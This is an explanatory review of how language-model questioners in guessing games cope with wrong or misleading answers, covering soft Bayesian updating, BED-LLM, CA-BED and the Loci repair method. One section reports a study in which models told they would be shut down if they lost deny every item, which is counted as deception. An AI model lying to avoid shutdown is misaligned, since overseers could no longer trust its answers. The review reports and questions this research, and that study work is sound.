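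The researchers removed these errors from their own tests of Uncertainty of Thoughts and Game of Thought by saving the planner's sorted lists and using them as the answers, instead of asking a separate answerer. For example, if the planner puts a *Tyrannosaurus rex* among the non-living things, the reply is that it is not living. Even if that classification is debatable, the reply cannot mislead the planner because it matches the planner's own list.

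Cui and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because both methods get the same treatment. That is reasonable, but the lengths they report assume an answerer who always agrees with the planner. If a separate answerer disagreed with the planner about the target on 2% of questions, a ten-question search would lose the target in about 18% of games.

### Audits that found few harmful errors

Other researchers have checked their answerers and found that false answers explain few of the failures. In the Twenty Questions games of *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (August 2026), GPT-5-mini could reply "yes", "no" or "pass". To check its answers, the researchers had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer the same questions. GPT-5-mini disagreed with them on only 0.1% of the 1,669 turns where both gave the same definite answer. The researchers found no errors in 110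 of 111 games, yet the questioner failed in 72% of them.

That audit excludes turns on which the stronger models disagreed or passed, so it leaves out many of the questions most likely to cause trouble. A human annotator who labelled 300 questions without seeing the model's answers disagreed with GPT-5-mini on about 5% of them. Many such disagreements are over whether to give a definite answer or pass. For example, when asked whether a Christmas tree is a living thing, GPT-5-mini and the annotator both passed, while Qwen3-30B answered no. An unjustified "no" can eliminate the target, which is worse than wasting a question on an unnecessary "pass".

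The researchers also gave the same completed dialogues to different models and asked each to name the target. Stronger models named it more often, so some failures came from poor use of the answers rather than from the answers themselves.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE 20Q*, tested the effect of replacing the usual answerer with a better one. In their game, the questioner sees eight possible uses of a hidden object, such as piercing through something, and has to find the right one by asking up to 20 yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. The usual answerer, Qwen3-14B, agreed with human labels on 93.4% of 300 questions. Agreement was 98.0% for questions about material but only 84.8% for those about size, such as whether the object is larger than a shoebox.

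Jiang and colleagues then replaced Qwen3-14B with GPT-5 as the answerer and had six questioners replay all 1,009 games. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 95.5% of the time. Success rates changed by at most 2.6 percentage points, and by 1.5 on average. Two of the six questioners did worse with the more accurate answerer. Jiang and colleagues state that the ranking did not change, but in their figures the two weakest questioners, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, swap places.

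This test is limited because GPT-5 removes only about a third of the disagreements with the human labels, so it cannot show what would happen with perfect answers. Still, people playing under the same rules won 64% of their games, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 46%, so better questioning was possible under those rules.

The number of spare questions helps to explain why errors mattered more in Potash's game. Jiang and colleagues allow 20 questions to identify one of eight possible uses, which takes only three perfect yes/no splits. A questioner who receives one wrong answer can therefore collect more evidence and weigh it against the mistake. Potash's game has 1,024 paragraphs and ten questions, which leaves none spare even if every split is perfect, so the questioner usually loses after one answer that eliminates the target.

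### True answers that mislead

A true answer can still point to the wrong target. Free-form replies can mislead in more ways than yes/no answers because the answerer chooses which facts to mention and how precisely to state them. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) allowed free-form replies in games about 858 everyday objects. The questioner could ask up to 50 questions and had no list of candidates. In the main tests, Llama 3.3 70B (2024) both asked and answered the questions.

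Hutson and colleagues measured how much each reply reveals by having another model score the ideas the reply suggests. In one of their examples, the answerer says that an object is "shiny and metallic". The model gives "metal" a score of 0.9, "steel" 0.7 and "aluminium" 0.6, and the program multiplies the weight of each idea by e raised to that idea's score. If the object is a brass trumpet, the reply is true, but it doubles the weight of steel and leaves the weight of brass unchanged. Steel is then twice as likely as brass if the two were equally likely before.

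The program only adjusts weights, so a later reply can correct this impression. But a questioner that kept only the steel and aluminium objects would eliminate the trumpet even though the answer was true.

Misleading replies seem to have decided few of these games. When the prompt required free-form questions except for final guesses, Llama found the object 97.4% of the time, so bad answers can have caused it to fail in at most 2.6% of those games. It succeeded 32.1% of the time when it could ask only yes/no questions, and 39.4% without either restriction, when only 5.9% of its questions were open-ended. It often asked nearly identical questions in a row, such as whether the object came from Ohio, New York or Germany. Forbidding two consecutive questions of the same type raised its success rate to 80.0%.

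Medical conversations seem to be riskier. In the clinical tasks of *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, the answerer matches the doctor's question to a fact about the patient. The researchers checked 200 of its responses by hand and found clear mismatches in 7% and borderline ones in 5%. For example, it matched a question about the type of hair loss to one about whether the hair loss had lasted less than a year. The doctor could then receive a true fact about the patient that answers a different question from the one asked.

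### Answerers that deny every item

Unlike these studies, *Lying to Win* (2026) gives the answerer a reason to lie. A model silently selects an object from a short list, such as fruits or planets, and must keep it throughout the game. The game includes a question about each object on the list, asking whether it is the selected one. The true answer to one of these questions must be yes, so the study counts a model as deceptive if it answers no to all of them. In one condition, the prompt adds that the model will be "immediately terminated and shut down" if it loses.

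The results under this threat vary widely. One set shows no deception in any of ten categories, while another shows it in 33% of games about stationery, 29% of games about fruit, and 17% each for animals and cutlery. These percentages come from few games. There were six orders of questions for stationery and 24 for fruit, so 33% would correspond to two stationery games and 29% to seven fruit games.

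A model that denies every item in a guessing game may not be lying, because it may never have selected one. If it keeps no private record between turns, it may make up each answer as it goes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) studies this possibility, which it calls deferred commitment, using a game with ten numbered options. Some versions include a line in the model's instructions such as "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", so the secret exists before the first question. If a model stops denying every item once it has a written secret, the lack of a fixed choice explains its earlier denials better than deception does. Potash, Hutson and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the answerer the target in writing.

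An answerer that has not chosen a target can still give consistent answers. If its answers always fit at least one candidate, the task is as hard for the questioner as it is with a truthful adversary who delays choosing a target. If it denies every candidate on a complete list, the questioner can infer that at least one answer was false. The single false "No" about Vocento could not be detected this way, because exactly one paragraph still fitted every answer.

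## Questioners that allow for wrong answers

The false "No" about Vocento decided the game because the questioner treated every paragraph that conflicted with an answer as impossible. A questioner can instead treat conflicting candidates as unlikely. This method, called soft updating, uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It requires an estimate, ε, of how often the answerer is wrong, and ε must be below one half. After each answer, the questioner multiplies the probability of each candidate that fits the answer by 1 − ε and the probability of each one that conflicts with it by ε, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If ε is zero, soft updating becomes hard elimination.

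### One false answer among eight items

Suppose the target is the lemon, ε is 0.1, and the answerer wrongly says that the item is a bird. Each of the eight items starts with a probability of 0.125. Multiplying gives 0.1125 for each bird and 0.0125 for each fruit. These add up to 0.5, so rescaling doubles them to 0.225 and 0.025. The table shows the probabilities of the lemon and the eagle through six more answers, all true.

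| Question | Answer | Lemon | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a bird? | Yes (false) | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Is it a water bird? | No | 4.2% | 37.5% |
| Is it the owl? | No | 6.3% | 56.3% |
| Is it the eagle? | No | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Is it a fruit? | Yes | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Is it a yellow fruit? | Yes | 44.0% | 0.5% |
| Is it the lemon? | Yes | 87.6% | 0.1% |

With hard elimination, the questioner would name the eagle after the third answer. With soft updating, it gives the eagle a probability of only 56% and keeps asking. After the fourth answer, every item conflicts with exactly one answer, so all eight are equally likely again. The false answer has wasted four questions, but the lemon is still a candidate, and three more true answers raise its probability to 88%.

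When all candidates start out equally likely, their ranking depends only on how many answers each one conflicts with. Each extra conflict divides a candidate's probability relative to the others by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1.

### What a noisy answer is worth

If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, the expected information gain of a question is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H is the entropy of a yes/no event with the given probability. The questioner hears yes either because the true answer is yes and the answerer reports it correctly, or because the true answer is no and the answerer makes a mistake. The probabilities of these two cases, (1 − ε)p and ε(1 − p), add up to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The first term is therefore the uncertainty about which reply will come. The second term is the uncertainty about the reply that would remain even if the questioner already knew the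 target, because the answerer might still slip. Only the difference is information about the target.

If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a question that splits eight equally likely items evenly gains 0.53 bits, the channel capacity, instead of the 1 bit it would gain without noise. "Is it the owl?", which asks about a single item, gains 0.25 bits instead of 0.54. The even split is still the best question, and its relative advantage grows slightly.

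The formula also gives the value of checking an earlier answer. If answers are always true, repeating a question gains no information. With 10% noise, one yes to "Is it a bird?" leaves the probability of a bird at 90%, and asking again gains 0.21 bits. A new question that splits the remaining probability evenly gains 0.53 bits, so the questioner asks that first. It repeats the earlier question only when that would gain more information than any other question.

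### A noisy game of Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) built a questioner on this formula in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Their study uses a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. One player, the Captain, has up to 15 yes/no questions and 40 shots to find ships hidden on a grid of 64 tiles. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board and answers the questions.

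The researchers first measured how reliable the answerers were. They had 42 people play 126 games in pairs, and wrote correct answers to 931 of the questions the players asked. The human Spotters answered 92.5% of these correctly. Fifteen language models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored from 52.5% for GPT-4o-mini, barely better than guessing, to 92.8%. Letting the models reason and write a short program to check the board raised their accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4 improved from 86.8% to 94.4%.

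The models made more errors on questions that depended on the earlier dialogue, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" GPT-4o answered 60.4% of these correctly, compared with 72.8% of the questions that the board alone could settle. Humans answered 91.9% and 92.8% correctly. A single value of ε therefore fits the people in this study better than it fits the models.

There are too many possible boards to list, so the Bayesian Captain keeps a weighted sample of them. A language model proposes up to ten questions and translates each into a program. Running the program on every sampled board gives p, and the Captain asks the question with the highest expected gain. After the answer, it applies soft updating with ε = 0.1. Grand and colleagues based this value on the accuracy of GPT-5, the Spotter in these tests. Other parts of the system fire at the tile most likely to contain a ship and look one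 step ahead to decide whether to ask or fire.

Choosing questions this way raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, and the best result reached 94.2% of the 0.53-bit limit. The share of Llama 4 Scout's questions that could reveal nothing new fell from 18.5% to 0.2%. But better questions alone hardly improved play. The targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines shot accuracy with the share of ship tiles hit, rose by less than 0.03 for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o. With the Bayesian shots and decisions added, it rose from 0.367 to 0.764 for Llama 4 Scout and from 0.450 to 0.782 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 0.716 by itself and did not benefit significantly from help with its questions or shots.

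The weaker models thus gained mainly from making better use of the answers. It is less clear how much they gained from allowing for wrong answers, because the main comparisons fix ε at 0.1 and include no Bayesian Captain that treats every answer as correct.

### Graded answers and conversation trees

A fixed ε suits questions that have one correct answer for each candidate. Many medical questions don't have one, since some patients with flu have a fever and others don't. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability of each reply for each candidate. If the estimated probability of a fever is 80% for flu and 5% for hay fever, a yes multiplies the odds of flu relative to hay fever by 16.

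Both these estimates and the patient's answer may be wrong, so CA-BED weakens the effect of the estimates. It multiplies each probability by 0.7 and adds 0.3, which turns 80% and 5% into 0.86 and 0.335. The yes then favours flu by a factor of only 2.6. The paper calls the 0.7 ε, which here stands for confidence in the estimates, not an error rate. When a question has a clear answer, candidates that fit the answer get a factor of 1 and those that conflict with it get 0.3. Soft updating with an error rate of 23% gives the same ratio, so CA-BED is much more cautious than the Battleship Captain.

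To choose a question, CA-BED builds a tree that alternates between questions and possible replies. It considers three questions at a time and looks two further steps ahead. It scores each path by the total reduction in entropy at its end. It then averages over replies, weighted by their probabilities, but at each later turn it counts only the best follow-up question. Uncertainty of Thoughts instead averages over all the follow-up questions. The dialogue ends when one candidate reaches a probability of 80% or the questions run out.

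Arnould and colleagues tested the method in June 2026 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both questioner and answerer. The tests were Twenty Questions with 111 possible targets and a set of 100 murder mysteries, each with five suspects to question. To isolate the effect of not deleting candidates, they also added the weakening step to Uncertainty of Thoughts.

| Method | Twenty Questions: success | Average turns | Murder mysteries: success | Average turns |
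|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, hard elimination | 60.4% | 7.2 | 29.0% | 2.7 |
| The same with soft updating, stops at 80% | 90.1% | 12.8 | 33.0% | 5.3 |
| The same with soft updating, stops at 100% | 89.2% | 19.8 | 41.0% | 10.0 |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 12.8 | 46.0% | 7.9 |

In Twenty Questions, the same planner's success rate was almost 30 percentage points higher with soft updating than with hard elimination. The researchers planted no false answers, so the improvement presumably comes from cases where the answerer's reply conflicted with the planner's assessment of the target. With hard elimination, the planner stopped after about seven of its twenty questions, close to the minimum needed to identify one of 111 items. It asked about six more with soft updating, using them to confirm or correct its initial conclusion.

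The stopping rule has to match the updating rule. Soft updating never brings a candidate's probability to exactly 100%, so the version that required certainty before stopping used nearly every available turn and did no better in Twenty Questions.

There is weaker evidence that CA-BED's graded estimates add anything beyond this. In Twenty Questions, the simpler soft planner did slightly better than CA-BED with DeepSeek as the questioner, and slightly worse with GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the murder mysteries, CA-BED led by 46% to 33%, but the simpler planner reached 41% when it used all ten turns, and the remaining gap of five points is well within the margin of error.

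Multiple-choice questions raised CA-BED's success in Twenty Questions to 89.2% and cut the average game to 8.8 turns. In the murder mysteries, success fell to 38.0% because the model often wrote overlapping options, and the answerer's choice then distorted the probabilities.

Another result suggests that CA-BED does not always ask better questions. Arnould and colleagues gave the finished murder-mystery dialogues to a stronger reasoning model and asked it to name the culprit. It succeeded with 94.9% of the dialogues from a directly prompted questioner, but with 43.0% of those from CA-BED. The directly prompted questioner had solved 27.6% of the mysteries itself. The researchers suggest that its dialogues were easier to interpret because it often tested specific guesses.

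### The strict filter in BED-LLM

BED-LLM, a 2025 method by Choudhury and colleagues, allows for uncertain answers when it chooses a question but deletes candidates when it updates on the answer. It has no fixed list of targets, so a language model keeps proposing candidates, at least 15 at a time if possible. For each candidate, the model estimates how probable each past answer would be if that candidate were the target. The program rejects the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely.

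The threshold keeps the right candidate after a debatable answer but not after a plainly false one. If the item is a lemon and the answerer says it is a bird, the model will give that answer a probability near zero, and the filter will reject the lemon. The filter checks the whole history at every turn, so it will reject the lemon again if the model proposes it later. It also treats all the candidates that pass as equal. A candidate for which each of five answers has a probability of 0.25 counts the same as one for which each has 0.95, whereas multiplying the probabilities would make the second nearly 800 times as likely.

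Yet removing the filter made the results much worse when Choudhury and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on animals, celebrities and things. Success fell in all 18 combinations of model and category, by 44 percentage points on average, and from 93% to 25% for GPT-4o on animals. The models tended not to take earlier answers into account. In one game, GPT-4o-mini proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after it was told that the person was male. A strict filter corrects such mistakes, but it also makes the questioner more vulnerable to wrong answers.

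A second test removed the term for the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the target were known, which corresponds to H(ε) in the simpler formula. Success again fell in all 18 combinations, by 13 points on average. In BED-LLM this term varies with the question. For example, it may be hard to predict whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal, and almost as hard when the celebrity's identity is known. The answer would therefore reveal almost nothing about who the celebrity is, even though the two replies are about equally likely.

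### Can a model update its own beliefs?

These systems calculate or filter probabilities outside the language model because earlier models did it badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) examined whether this is still necessary by comparing models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner in Twenty Questions about animals and in ProteinWorld, an invented laboratory with eight classes of protein and six experiments. ProteinWorld's instructions give the exact statistical spread of every measurement, so a program can calculate the correct probabilities.

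Without a reasoning mode, every model ended the search giving the true target a probability that was on average at least 30 percentage points below the ideal reasoner's. In a small example with four proteins, one measurement should have left two of them with probabilities of 96.7% and 3.3%, but Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, gave 64.3% and 35.7%. With reasoning switched on, it found the correct figures, and it matched the ideal reasoner across the simpler ProteinWorld tasks. In Twenty Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

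A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a computer simulation, but in the example Filbry and colleagues examined, it had no way to run one and invented the results. When they told it not to simulate, it gave zero probability to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 16% and 26%. Later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, so this mistake has the same effect as hard elimination. With a programming tool, the model came within 1.5 percentage points of every correct figure.

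Filbry and colleagues also rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt that told the model to carry out a similar procedure within its own reasoning. With three newer reasoning models, the prompt did about as well, so running the procedure outside the model may be unnecessary for such models. But in ProteinWorld, the model is told how noisy each measurement is, while a model questioning a patient or customer has to estimate how reliable the replies are.

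### Tests with planted lies

A brief search found no experiment in which language models play the Rényi–Ulam game or receive deliberately false answers in Twenty Questions. The closest is the heavy-coin puzzle with the unreliable balance, one of 96 tasks on which *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* compares 19 models. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, came first in five of the six types of task. It scored over 70% on most easy tasks but averaged below 40% on some types of hard task.

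These scores combine the coin puzzle with many other tasks, so they do not measure the effect of the false weighings separately. The study attributes many failures to poor planning of which test to run next. Poor planning would matter in a game with lies, where the questioner has to decide which earlier answers to check. Nobody has so far tested how deliberate lies affect soft updating, so for now the effect can only be calculated.

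### If the assumed error rate is wrong

Suppose two candidates remain, and the questioner asks questions that separate them until one reaches 95% probability. Each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, but the questioner may assume a different error rate.

| Assumed error rate | Lead needed to stop (answers) | Questioner's confidence | Actual success | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
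| 1% | 1 | 99.0% | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 96.7% | 99.6% | 6.6 |

If the estimate of the error rate ε is too low, the questioner stops early with a result that is often wrong. Overestimating ε leads to more questions but a more reliable result, so it is safer when a wrong diagnosis is worse than a long consultation. For a given set of answers, the same candidate ranks first at any ε between zero and one half, so the estimate mainly affects when the questioner stops and what it asks next.

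Grand and colleagues suggest estimating ε separately for each answerer, since people adjust to how reliable their partners seem. Even then, one ε per answerer may not be enough. In Potash's games, nearly all of Claude Opus 5's errors were false denials. If an answerer wrongly denies 20% of true statements but wrongly confirms only 1% of false ones, a yes favours the candidates it fits by 80 to 1, while a no favours them by only about 5 to 1. A questioner that used the same ε for both answers would give too much weight to a no and too little to a yes.

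### If the errors persist

Soft updating treats every reply as separate evidence. In the lemon example, the fifth question checks the same fact as the first. If the answerer believes that a lemon is not a fruit, the fifth answer is false too, and each bird goes back to 22.5%. The questioner then rules out the birds one by one, returns to equal probabilities and asks about fruit again, and this cycle can repeat forever.

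Asking the same question several times in a row is worse. Three false replies lead the questioner to rate each bird 729 times more likely than each fruit, although three replies provide no more evidence than one. A questioner that suspects persistent errors should count the repeated answer once and ask about something else, such as whether the item tastes sour or can fly.

Rewording a question doesn't guarantee new evidence. CA-BED, for example, assumes that replies are independent of each other once the target is known. But a patient who misunderstands what counts as a fever may also give wrong answers about when it began and how long it lasted, and CA-BED would combine these answers as if they were independent. *Taming the Noisy Oracle*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a system that models how a language model's answers about related items may be biased and adds checks to confirm its conclusions.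 The results so far are preliminary and come from synthetic data.

### If an opponent chooses when to lie

The timing of a lie also matters. Dagan and colleagues showed that a questioner can detect an early lie from a suspicious run of identical answers later. No later answers can contradict a lie told just before the questioner stops, so an opponent who can predict the questioner's probabilities will save lies for that moment.

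Suppose the target is the lemon, ε is 0.1, and the questioner stops when an item reaches 95% probability. The opponent truthfully says that the item is a fruit and that it is yellow. The opponent then falsely answers no to "Is it the lemon?", which raises the banana's probability to 72%. A false yes to "Is it the banana?" raises it to 96%, and the questioner names the banana. Raising the threshold to 99% would not prevent this, because one more false yes to the same question would bring the banana to 99.5%.

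The 96% is correct on average. If errors were random and all items equally likely, the banana would be the target in 96 of every 100 searches that produced these four answers. But an opponent can produce the same answers every time the target is the lemon, and the questioner then fails every time. The formula for information gain is limited in a similar way, because it weights each reply by its probability, while an opponent can always choose the less helpful reply. Even an opponent who never lies can pick the target that takes longest to find, and soft updating doesn't protect against that either.

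A questioner that needs a guarantee can keep the same count of conflicts, but it must set a limit on the number of lies it allows for and continue until only one candidate's conflicts are within that limit, however improbable the others have become. If this opponent can lie up to twice, the counting argument shows that eight items need at least nine questions, so a rule that can stop after four is not safe.

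## Finding and undoing a wrong answer after a failed guess

A questioner that uses hard elimination may narrow the search to one candidate, guess it and learn that it is wrong. No other candidate fitted the recorded answers, so at least one of those answers must have removed the target, but the failed guess doesn't show which. More questions can't find the target while it is missing from the candidate set, and starting again would discard the true answers along with the false ones.

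*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) describes Loci (Localization Of Corrupted Inferences), a method for finding the answer that caused a failed guess. Loci works with updates, the questioner's records of which candidates fit each answer and which conflict with it.

### False answers and misread answers

Morosini and colleagues assume that the user answers truthfully and the assistant sometimes misunderstands. In their example, the assistant asks when the user would like to depart, and the user replies, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. and deletes every later flight, including the one the user wants. If the user had said "before 6 p.m." by mistake, the assistant would have understood correctly and deleted the same flights. Loci treats both cases alike because it calculates its scores from the recorded updates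 and the rejected guess.

When the questioner misreads an answer, the user's words in the transcript contradict the questioner's record, and an honest user who hears the record read back will correct it. When the user gives a false answer, the transcript and the record agree, and asking again helps only if the user does not repeat the error.

### How Loci ranks the suspects

For each candidate, Loci identifies which updates would have to be wrong if that candidate were the target. It then weighs the candidates by a form of soft updating, which assumes that each update is correct with probability ρ. Loci multiplies a candidate's prior probability by ρ for every update the candidate fits and by (1 − ρ)q for every update it conflicts with. Here q is the probability that an error would have produced this particular record, which Morosini and colleagues set to 1 in the yes/no tests. Loci then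 gives the rejected guess a probability of zero and rescales the rest to get b(x), the belief that x is the target.

The corruption score of an update is the total belief in the candidates that conflict with it:

cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over every candidate x that update i excludes.

This is the probability, under the assumed reliability, that update i removed the target.

Suppose the candidates are an owl, a duck, a lemon and a cherry, and the target is the lemon. The questioner asks whether the thing is red and hears no. It asks whether it is a bird and hears yes, which is false. It asks whether it swims and hears no. Only the owl fits all three answers, and the answerer rejects it. With equal priors and ρ = 0.9, the weights are as follows:

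| Candidate | "Not red" | "A bird" | "Doesn't swim" | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | Fits | Fits | Fits | Rejected | 0% |
| Duck | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | 0.081 | 47.4% |
| Lemon | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | 0.081 | 47.4% |
| Cherry | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | 0.009 | 5.3% |

"A bird" excludes the lemon and the cherry, so its corruption score is 52.6%. "Doesn't swim" excludes only the duck and scores 47.4%, and "not red" excludes only the cherry and scores 5.3%. The scores add up to about 105%, so the expected number of wrong updates is 1.05. The total exceeds 100% because "a bird" and "not red" would both be wrong if the target were the cherry, so the belief in the cherry counts towards both scores.

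A simpler method, Counting, gives each update one point for every candidate that conflicts with it and with no other update. Here it ties "a bird" with "doesn't swim", because it ignores the cherry. Morosini and colleagues prove that Counting picks the update most likely to be wrong if exactly one is wrong, all candidates start out equally likely, and all updates start out equally likely to be wrong. Loci should therefore outperform Counting mainly when several updates are wrong.

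### Keep, check or remove

Once the questioner has identified a suspect update, it can keep it, check it with the answerer or remove it without asking. A check takes one exchange. Removal takes none, but if the update was correct, the questioner may have to ask for the same information again. Loci decides by comparing the highest corruption score with two thresholds. It removes the update if the score reaches the upper threshold, checks it if the score is between the two, and otherwise keeps it and resumes the search. After a check or a removal, it moves on to the next suspect update.

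With thresholds of 20% and 80%, chosen here for illustration, the questioner checks "a bird", learns that it is wrong and removes it. The researchers don't let a failed check change the beliefs, because in a yes/no game a failed check would also reveal the correct answer. "Doesn't swim" therefore still scores 47.4%, so the questioner checks it too. The answerer confirms it, which rules out the duck and leaves "not red" with a score of 10%. The questioner keeps "not red" and names the lemon, after two extra exchanges.

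An upper threshold of 50% would save one of these. The questioner would remove "a bird" without asking, check "doesn't swim" and name the lemon. But if the target were the duck, it would have removed a true answer and would then need two exchanges to reach the duck, instead of one with the more cautious setting.

### Tests with planted errors

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on the animals, foods, objects and places from the Twenty Questions tests in Uncertainty of Thoughts, with 21 to 37 candidates in each group. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, chose questions from a fixed list. At each turn, the program had a chance of between 10% and 50% of replacing the correct update with one that excluded the target. Repair began when the questioner guessed wrong or had no candidates left.

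At the highest error rate, Loci's top suspect was a wrong update in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for Counting. A random choice was right 54.9% of the time, because more than half of the updates in those games were wrong. At an error rate of 10%, Loci was right in 50.9% of games and Counting in 50.0%, and at 20% the two were again about equally accurate. The lower rates are closer to what Potash found, where the least accurate answerer was wrong about 10% of the time.

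The researchers also helped Loci at the highest error rate by setting ρ to match it. When they instead assumed 90% reliability, although half the updates were at risk of being wrong, its success fell to 64.3%, barely above Counting. With that setting, Loci assigns very little belief to a target that conflicts with several wrong updates.

The second measure was the number of additional questions, checks and wrong guesses before the questioner named the target. The table gives averages for these games and for two later tests. Under "last", the questioner treats its most recent update as the most likely mistake. Under "restart", it discards everything except the fact that the rejected guess was wrong.

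| Method | Planted errors, 10% rate | Planted errors, all rates | Free conversation | Travel dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last, always check | 8.51 | 13.84 | 20.17 | 3.54 |
| Counting, always check | 7.36 | 13.48 | 20.97 | 3.33 |
| Restart | 16.36 | 63.76 | 41.84 | 3.17 |
| Loci, always check | 6.98 | 12.04 | 11.97 | 3.22 |
| Loci, always remove | 7.36 | 30.18 | 11.10 | 2.13 |
| Loci, two thresholds | 6.31 | 9.99 | 8.14 | 2.63 |

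With planted errors, Loci needed 9.99 extra exchanges on average, against 13.48 for Counting. Better ranking accounts for 1.44 of the 3.49 exchanges saved, and the choice between checking and removing accounts for the rest. The researchers tuned the thresholds on other targets in the same group, at the same error rate, so anyone using the method elsewhere would need a similar set of failed searches with known targets.

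Restarting took many exchanges because the program kept planting errors. At a 50% error rate, few new attempts avoided all of them, and the average reached 122 exchanges. With 200 bird species as candidates, restarting took an average of 428 exchanges across all error rates, compared with 20.5 for Loci.

### Free conversation and travel requests

In the second test, the researchers planted no errors. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions, judged which candidates fitted each answer and also played the user, so errors could arise when the simulated user answered falsely or the questioner misclassified the target. Loci's recovery cost was 46% to 79% lower than that of the best competing method in each group. Using Loci's ranking but checking every suspect reduced recovery cost by 35% to 50%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the tuned thresholds.

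These conversations had no labels for wrong updates, so the researchers had a stronger model, Fable 5, answer the same questions about the known target in 20 failed games about animals. They counted an update as wrong if the simulated user's answer contradicted Fable 5's. By this standard, the update Loci ranked as most likely to be wrong was wrong in 15 games, and the most recent update was wrong in nine. These errors came from false answers rather than misread ones, which supports using the method for both kinds of error, although 20 games is a small sample.

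The results were similar with Qwen3-8B, another small model. They were less consistent when the simulated user couldn't see the earlier conversation. The two-threshold policy then had the lowest cost in only two of the four groups, and another version of Loci did best in the other two.

The third test used MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which people look for hotels, restaurants and attractions. The researchers changed some of the recorded requirements, for example from a hotel in the east to one in the west. Loci identified a wrong update first in 75.8% of failures, compared with 65.5% for Counting, and it was ahead at every error rate. It needed an average of 2.63 extra exchanges, compared with 3.17 for restarting, the best competing method.

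But always removing the top suspect took only 2.13, because every new answer in this test was correct and the questioner could easily ask again for a requirement it had deleted. Reliable answers also explain why restarting took about the same effort at every error rate. Checking is more useful when new answers may be wrong too, as in the games with planted errors, where always removing the suspect tripled the effort.

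### Can a model find its own mistake?

A language model could also look for its own error. Morosini and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the questions and answers from its failed games, the candidates it had kept after each answer and the rejected guesses, and asked it to rank the possible sources of the error. With this ranking, recovery took 21.2 exchanges on average, close to the 21.9 needed in the main comparison when the questioner checked updates in random order. With Loci's ranking, it took 12.5. The researchers suggest that the false belief behind the mistake also misled the model when it reviewed the game. For instance, a model that wrongly classifies penguins as able to fly will not flag its deletion of the penguin after an answer that the target cannot fly.

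In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models of that time were poor at finding the error in a faulty chain of reasoning, but could often repair the chain once told where the error was.

Larger models have since been tested on a related task by Deng and colleagues.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (*DeFA*, 2026) gave GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max the records of 184 failed runs by AI agents and asked them to find the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. When the models read the whole record at once, they identified the right step in 15% to 18% of cases. A procedure that first mapped which earlier steps each step relied on raised this to between 49% and 53%. On a second set of runs, with errors planted by other researchers, the same models identified the right step in 68% to 72% of cases unaided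 and 76% to 80% with the procedure. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so Loci's results with planted errors also call for caution. Nobody has yet compared Loci with a leading model that reviews its own failed game.

### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

Even after a program deletes an update from a list, the language model still rereads the conversation, including its own earlier conclusions. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several turns. Scores averaged 39% lower when the information came in pieces. The models guessed at missing details, proposed complete solutions too early and kept relying on those solutions after new information had made them wrong.

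Repeating the information only partly solved the problem. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 out of 100 when it received the pieces one by one, 76.6 when a final message restated them all, and 90.9 when it received them all at the start of a new conversation. The earlier exchanges probably account for much of the gap between the last two scores. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect everything they have said and take it to a new conversation. Unlike the restart in the Loci tests, this keeps the user's information, but it also carries over any false answer.

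Newer models still have this weakness, though to a lesser degree. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced all their earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong result, this made 51% of the failed conversations succeed but 15% of the successful ones fail. The second effect doesn't apply to a questioner whose guess has just failed, so removing all its earlier replies looks better for it than these figures suggest.

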